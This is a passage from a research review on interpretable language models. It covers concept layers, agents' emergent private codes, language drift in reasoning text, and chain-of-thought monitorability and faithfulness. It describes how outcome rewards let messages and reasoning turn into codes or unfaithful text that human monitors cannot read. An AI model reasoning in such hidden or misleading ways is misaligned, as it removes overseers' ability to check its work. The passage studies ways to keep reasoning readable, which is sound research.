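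The company Guide Labs has applied concept supervision on a much larger scale. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a layer placed between a transformer and its output head. From the transformer's hidden state h, it computes a probability kᵢ for each named concept and uⱼ for each unnamed one. Every concept has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the output head receives only the weighted sum

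h̄ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ.

The head is linear, so the score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts. Setting kᵢ to zero removes that concept's direct contribution. Training combines four losses:

- The token loss is the usual error in predicting text, computed from h̄.
- The concept loss uses labels that say whether a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not where. If pₜ is the concept's probability at token t, its probability for the passage is 1 − Πₜ(1 − pₜ). Three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.875.
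- The independence loss penalises covariance between the named and unnamed parts of h̄.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to supply whatever the correct named concepts leave out of h.

In the company's tests, models with the concept layer did almost as well on five standard benchmarks as models without it.

The exact sum shows how much each concept contributed, but not whether the concept matches its name. The kᵢ are scores, so their exact values can carry extra information, as the fur score did. The independence loss penalizes only linear relationships, and Mahinpei and colleagues showed how much information can remain after decorrelation. Unnamed concepts also typically far outnumber named ones, so the named ones may explain only part of a prediction.

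Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports how such models change with size and training data, using a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. The company fitted each of four measures m to the formula

m = e ± (A_P P^(−α) + A_D D^(−β)),

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. It found that larger models detected concepts more accurately and separated named from unnamed ones more cleanly, while more data brought the concepts' vectors closer to their human labels. To measure closeness, it checked which words a concept's vector makes more likely and whether they match the concept's name and description. A "legal" concept, for instance, should favour words such as "court".

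Guide Labs was testing its own product, with measures designed around its own architecture. In its 2025 results, concept detection stayed flat as models grew, though the company measured detection differently then. The finding about data is plausible, since more examples give the model more chances to learn which words go with a concept. But a concept's vector could favour all the right words while its exact score also encodes something else. None of the four measures compares the information in a concept's score with the information in its true label, so they wouldn't detect such leakage.

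## Keeping learned language and reasoning text readable

Concept supervision requires people to name and label each variable. Messages between two agents, and the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, are also representations, but they use words that already have shared meanings, so they may be readable without labels. If training rewards only the result, however, the words can change their meanings or turn into a private code.

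### Codes that agents invent

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two agents on a guessing game. The answerer sees one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes. The questioner can't see the object but knows which two attributes it has to guess, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer sends one back. The symbols have no meaning at first. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the guess is right and −10 if it is wrong.

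When each agent had 64 symbols, the two agents learned to guess every training object correctly. But the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols to identify the whole object. For example, the symbol pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant a red filled triangle, and no separate symbols stood for "red" or "triangle". The agents therefore had no agreed code for objects they hadn't met in training, and they got both attributes of those objects right only about a quarter of the time.

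The recoding argument applies here, with the answerer as the encoder and the questioner as the output head, so the reward can't prevent such codes. Kottur and colleagues therefore restricted the agents and left the reward unchanged. The agents reached 100% on the training objects in all three versions.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers round 1 | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
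| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

In the second version, the agents developed a code in which the second answer meant nothing without the first. They had one question symbol per attribute and one answer symbol per value, but did not use the seemingly obvious solution of a word for each. Their code was possible because two answers drawn from 12 symbols allow 144 combinations, far more than the 16 possible results of a task.

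In the third version, two answers allow exactly 16 combinations, and an answerer without memory can't give a symbol different meanings in different rounds. The agents then settled on a code that a person could learn. One agent sends Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour. The answer 1 means "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X, and the exchange for a red square is Y, 2, X, 4. The code still isn't English, and the agents needed restrictions chosen to fit this game to reach it.

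### When a speaker of English drifts away from it

Another option is to start with agents that already produce English. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, pretrained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate English into German, then trained the two together to translate French image captions into German. The first agent's reward was the probability that the second agent assigned to the correct German caption. This reward does not require the message between them to remain English, and the message's gradual departure from English is known as language drift.

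To limit the drift, Lee and colleagues added two terms to the reward:

log p_B(German | message) + β₁ log p_LM(message) + β₂ log p_G(image | message).

The first term is the task reward. The second comes from a separate language model and is high when the message is plausible English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to photographs and is high when the message fits the photograph that the French caption describes. The agents never receive the photograph.

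The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. These runs used a language model trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training on the captions | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, task reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward and images | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task reward and language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
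| All three terms | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When the agents were trained with the task reward alone, the German improved but the English got worse. One message for a picture of a child on a rock read "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second agent translated it into perfect German. In 15 of the 35 development captions where a human translator had written "child", the first agent wrote "punk". No training text used the word that way, so this meaning must have developed during the agents' training.

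A language model can't reliably catch such a swap, because "a punk is sitting on a rock" is good English. In principle, two agents could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. Photographs help expose the swap, because a caption about a punk is a poor match for a picture of a child. Lee and colleagues still found some swapped words when they used only the language-model term, but none when they added the image term. The image term alone did little to improve the English, because it doesn't enforce grammar.

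In this experiment, the extra terms kept the messages readable and also improved the German. The German likely improved in part because the second agent had learned from ordinary English and could use more of that knowledge when the messages stayed close to it. The method needs a photograph for every sentence, which limits it to language about visible things.

### Reinforcement on final answers

A language model that reasons in text is both the sender and the receiver of a message, because it writes its reasoning and then computes its answer from the question and that text. DeepSeek trained such a model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but that its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed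 English and Chinese.

The training method shows how odd wording can spread. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer's reward r becomes an advantage,

(r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each correct answer receives a reward of 1, the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training raises the probability of every word in an answer with a positive advantage, including any stray foreign word that did not help make the answer correct.

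DeepSeek also used a penalty for departing from a reference model, much like Lee and colleagues' language-model term, but its weight was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the reference could drift along with the model over 10,400 steps.

For the follow-up model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of readable examples and then added a language-consistency reward:

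(number of words in the target language) / (number of words in the reasoning).

Leaving aside the format reward, a correct answer to an English question earns 1.8 if its reasoning is 80% English and 2 if it is all English. DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency fell steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made performance in coding slightly lower, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

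The reward only counts words, so "punk" would score as well as "child". It shapes the form of the text, while the meaning depends on the readable examples and whatever habits the model retains from pretraining.

### Whether drift is unavoidable

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewards for final answers set no limit on drift. They define drift as the average KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the reasoning and answers people would write to those the model writes. For a question x, reasoning z and correct answer y, the expected reward is

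π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) π(z | x).

The reward depends only on this sum, so the probabilities of different reasoning texts can move arbitrarily far from those in human writing without lowering the reward. Supervised training on written examples limits how far they can move, because a model that gave some of those examples almost no probability would have a very high loss.

They also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift covers much more than readability, so this does not prove that capable models must become unreadable. If people answer a question correctly half the time, whichever reasoning they write, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning but answers correctly 90% of the time, its drift is 0.51. At 99% its drift is 1.61, although the reasoning is unchanged. A clear English proof that few people would have found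 also counts as drift.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that correct answers after incorrect reasoning would imply that the meaning of the reasoning had changed. That may sometimes be true, but a model could also improve by writing correct reasoning in plain words. The theorem does not quantify how much readability would be lost for a given gain in reward.

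In their experiments, models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under supervised training when the task required behaviour that training couldn't draw out of the original model. Separate runs from the same model and data also developed different language, as expected if the reward doesn't determine which code a model uses.

### Measurements of readability

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the steps the user would need to reach the answer. Text in a different language from the question scores 0 for legibility. They graded only correct answers to hard questions, on the grounds that a model can solve easy ones without using its written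 reasoning.

All five models they tested scored high. Legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%. R1 reached 99.2% for legibility despite occasional switches to Chinese. The grader detected deliberate damage to the text, such as nonsense words and missing steps, but Emmons and colleagues warn that models may produce other kinds of unreadable text that it would miss.

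These models are from 2025, and the scores are averages over benchmark questions. Sullivan and Koller quote reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, found during an outside evaluation, in which the line "Ear illusions" appears between fragments of punctuation. They also describe online tools that translate the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. In one example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge". These examples don't show how common the problem is.

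Reasoning written in readable sentences can still leave out too much. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful a model's reasoning is to a less capable reader. They took 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, gave two small models increasingly long openings of each piece, starting with the first few per cent, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. The score for each of the 12 models is the small models' average accuracy over all these lengths.

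The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh, although Emmons and colleagues had given it 99.7% for legibility. Its reasoning is easy to follow sentence by sentence but seems to skip steps that a weaker model needs. More accurate models generally scored lower, with a correlation of −0.39, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third.

People found R1's reasoning harder to understand than the automatic grades suggest. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), they rated it 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort, the worst ratings of the four kinds of text in the study. Readers can evidently follow each sentence and still find the whole argument hard to understand.

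### Whether the hard-to-read parts help

If unreadable passages contribute to the answer, removing them should lower accuracy. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this for mixed languages in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. Their main model, QwQ-32B-Preview, switched between Chinese and English in 77% of its answers to Chinese mathematics questions and averaged about seven switches per question. Many switches were short, such as to the English word "undefined", which is one token for this model, while the Chinese equivalents need two and are more ambiguous.

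When Li and colleagues blocked all English words, accuracy on these questions fell by 5.6 percentage points. On questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, the same restriction improved accuracy, perhaps because the model had seen most such problems in Chinese. Switching languages can therefore help or hurt, and a probe that predicted which switches would help raised accuracy by up to 2.9 points when it guided the model's choice of language.

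The loss of 5.6 points is larger than the small drop DeepSeek reported, but Li and colleagues blocked a language in a finished model that had learned to use it, whereas DeepSeek's model could adapt to its reward during training. Li and colleagues also found that R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1, in 11% of answers to Chinese questions compared with 27%. This contradicts DeepSeek's account, possibly because Li and colleagues always took the most probable next word instead of sampling.

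*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the mix of languages in models' reasoning text mirrors the mix in their internal representations. Restricting which languages a model writes in may therefore change its text more than its internal processing.

Hard-to-read reasoning can also be good training material. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared models trained on R1's reasoning, on summaries or explanations of it, and on correct steps generated by an algorithm. Training on R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy, even though people rated it the least interpretable. The algorithm's steps, which people rated the most interpretable, gave the smallest improvement. This doesn't show that the confusing parts caused the gain, since R1's text is also much longer and more detailed than a summary.

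### Reasoning in vectors

Some models do without written reasoning altogether. In Coconut, a method from 2024, the model takes its last hidden state, a vector, and feeds it back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. With H for the network and U for everything it has received so far, each step is

z_k = H(U), followed by adding z_k to the end of U.

The model reasons in vectors for a fixed number of steps, then writes its answer in words. This saves time because a few vectors can replace a long text, but nobody can read the vectors directly. Coconut trains on the final answer and gradually replaces written steps with vectors. A later method, CODI, trains the hidden states to match those of a model that writes out its reasoning.

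Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add a decoder that ties each vector to one written step. The decoder is a second language model that receives only z_k and has to produce the k-th step s_k, such as "12 × 3 = 36". The total loss is

λ₁ × (error in the answer) + λ₂ × Σ_k −log p(s_k | z_k).

The second term is a reconstruction loss whose target is the written step rather than the whole input. Its gradient passes through the decoder into the vectors and the main model. After training, the main model runs without the decoder, so the method adds no computation at inference. Training requires problems with written steps, in this case 385,000 arithmetic word problems with their calculations.

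The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved.

| Model | No reasoning | Written steps | Vectors | Vectors trained with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Coconut) | 19.1 | 42.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 |
| LLaMA 1B (Coconut) | 28.8 | 58.4 | 33.2 | 42.2 |
| LLaMA 1B (CODI) | 28.8 | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA 3B (CODI) | 38.3 | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA 8B (CODI) | 39.5 | 71.7 | 61.1 | 64.1 |

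The decoder helped in every case, but only GPT-2, the smallest and oldest model, did better with vectors than with written steps. LLaMA 8B still did 7.6 points better with written steps, though on three other sets of arithmetic problems it averaged 65.2% with vectors and 62.6% with written steps.

Part of the decoder's benefit is that it protects against collapse. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of Coconut's vectors to five, one training run failed and accuracy dropped to 12.5%. The average distance between vectors in that run was 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful run and 32.8 with the decoder. The failed run's vectors mostly held numbers and had lost the information about whether to add or subtract them.

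With LLaMA 1B as the main model, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but decoders of 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered it to about 50%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the larger decoders' representations don't match those of the main model. Alternatively, a more powerful decoder may put less pressure on the vectors to be orderly, as with Zhu and colleagues' deeper heads. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

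### What the decoder reveals

Anyone who wants to inspect the model can keep the decoder and run it on new problems. One of Wei and colleagues' examples concerns a farmer with 120 watermelons. The decoder turned the four vectors into

1. 0.3 × 120 = 36
2. 120 − 36 = 84
3. ¾ × 84 = 63
4. 84 − 63 = 21

and the model's answer was 21. This is much more informative than looking up the words closest to each vector, which gives a jumble of numbers and symbols.

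But the decoder is a language model that can do arithmetic. If the third vector held only "¾ × 84", the decoder could calculate 63 and write the complete step. The decoded text may therefore include results that the vector doesn't contain. Like a successful probe, it also doesn't show that the main model used these steps to compute its answer.

Testing whether a model uses its vectors requires intervening on them. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes two interventions for Coconut, disturbing a vector and swapping it with one from another problem. If the vectors hold the reasoning, either change should affect the answer. In the watermelon problem, one could replace the second vector with one that decodes to "120 − 40 = 80" and check whether the answer becomes 20. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) combined several kinds of intervention on vector-based models and found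 that the vectors' influence is a matter of degree, so asking only whether a model uses a vector is too simple. It also found that a readable pattern in the vectors was not enough to show that they had caused the answer.

### Readable text and text that matters

The same question arises when a model reasons in words. A model might get 21 directly from the question and still write out four correct steps. The steps would be easy to read, but deleting them would not change the answer. The "punk" messages were the reverse case, misleading to a person but necessary for the second agent to write its German.

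Most of the losses in this section reward readability. The language-model term and the language-consistency reward score only the form of the text, and the image term scores whether the message fits the scene. SIM-CoT's decoder loss rewards vectors from which a reader can recover the written steps. None of these four objectives measures whether the answer depends on those steps. Emmons and colleagues distinguish legibility from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. They measure legibility and coverage, but not faithfulness.

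Rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure faithful reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether the reasoning affected the model's answer and whether it was enough to lead a separate checker to the same answer. Training on final answers alone did not reliably produce either property. A short round of supervised training on good examples beforehand improved both, as did adding a reward for the two properties. The added reward preserved accuracy and needed no expert examples.
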